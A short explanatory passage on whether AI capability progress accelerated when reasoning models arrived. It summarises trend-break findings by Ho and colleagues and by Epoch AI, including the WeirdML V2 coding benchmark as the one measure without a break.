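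A change of method can change the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that extending their index's trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived. Their best-fitting break came earlier, in April 2024, when the index's yearly rise went from 0.35 to 0.69, so reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration. The same procedure also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

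Epoch AI later found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures. On the fourth, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Forecasts that extended the earlier trends would have been too low on the first three measures and roughly right on WeirdML.
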